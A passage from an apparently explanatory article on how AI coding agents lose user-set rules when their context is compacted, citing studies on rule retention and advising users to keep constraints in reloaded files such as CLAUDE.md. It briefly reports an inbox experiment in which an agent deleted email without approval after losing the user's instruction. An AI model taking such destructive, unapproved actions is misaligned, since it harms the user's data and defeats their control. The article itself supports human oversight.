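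The user can also put lasting rules in a file that the software reloads. After compaction, Claude Code reloads the main CLAUDE.md file, but it reloads an instruction file in a subfolder only when Claude next works on a file in that subfolder. OpenClaw has a memory file that survives compaction, and Yue's agent wrote her rule there after the deletions.

Salle and colleagues tested saving the full history to a file before each compaction and including the file's location in the summary. This didn't improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers didn't report whether the transcript kept the rules from being lost. It seems unlikely to do so reliably, because an agent that doesn't know it has forgotten something has little reason to look it up. A transcript is more useful when the summary contains a hint, such as "the user gave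 special instructions about Contracts".

None of these remedies guarantees that the agent will obey. The agent in the inbox experiment could delete email without approval from outside the model. If the software had required the user to confirm each deletion, the user would have lost some time but no email when the agent lost the instruction.

### What happens to an approved brief

The 17% retention figure is weak evidence of how well a model can write a brief after an interview. An interview is much shorter than 100,000 tokens, finding the user's limits is one of its main purposes, and the user can correct the brief before work starts. Neither study included a brief that a user had read and approved.

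But once the agent starts work, an approved brief is as vulnerable to compaction as any other message. The prompt in the program-building test was much like a brief, with a goal and three clear rules at the start, and the first summary still dropped about a third of the rules. The user approved the original text, but the agent may later be working from a paraphrase of it.

Saving the brief as a file helps only if the agent reads it again. After compaction, Claude Code re-reads the most recently modified files, so it may skip a brief that hasn't changed in hours. If it picks a brief longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only the file's location. It is safer to put the side constraints in the main CLAUDE.md file, along with an instruction to re-read the full brief after every compaction.

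Decisions made during the work also need to go in the brief. If the designer replies on Wednesday that the rejected drafts must stay, that answer is only in the conversation until someone adds it to the brief.
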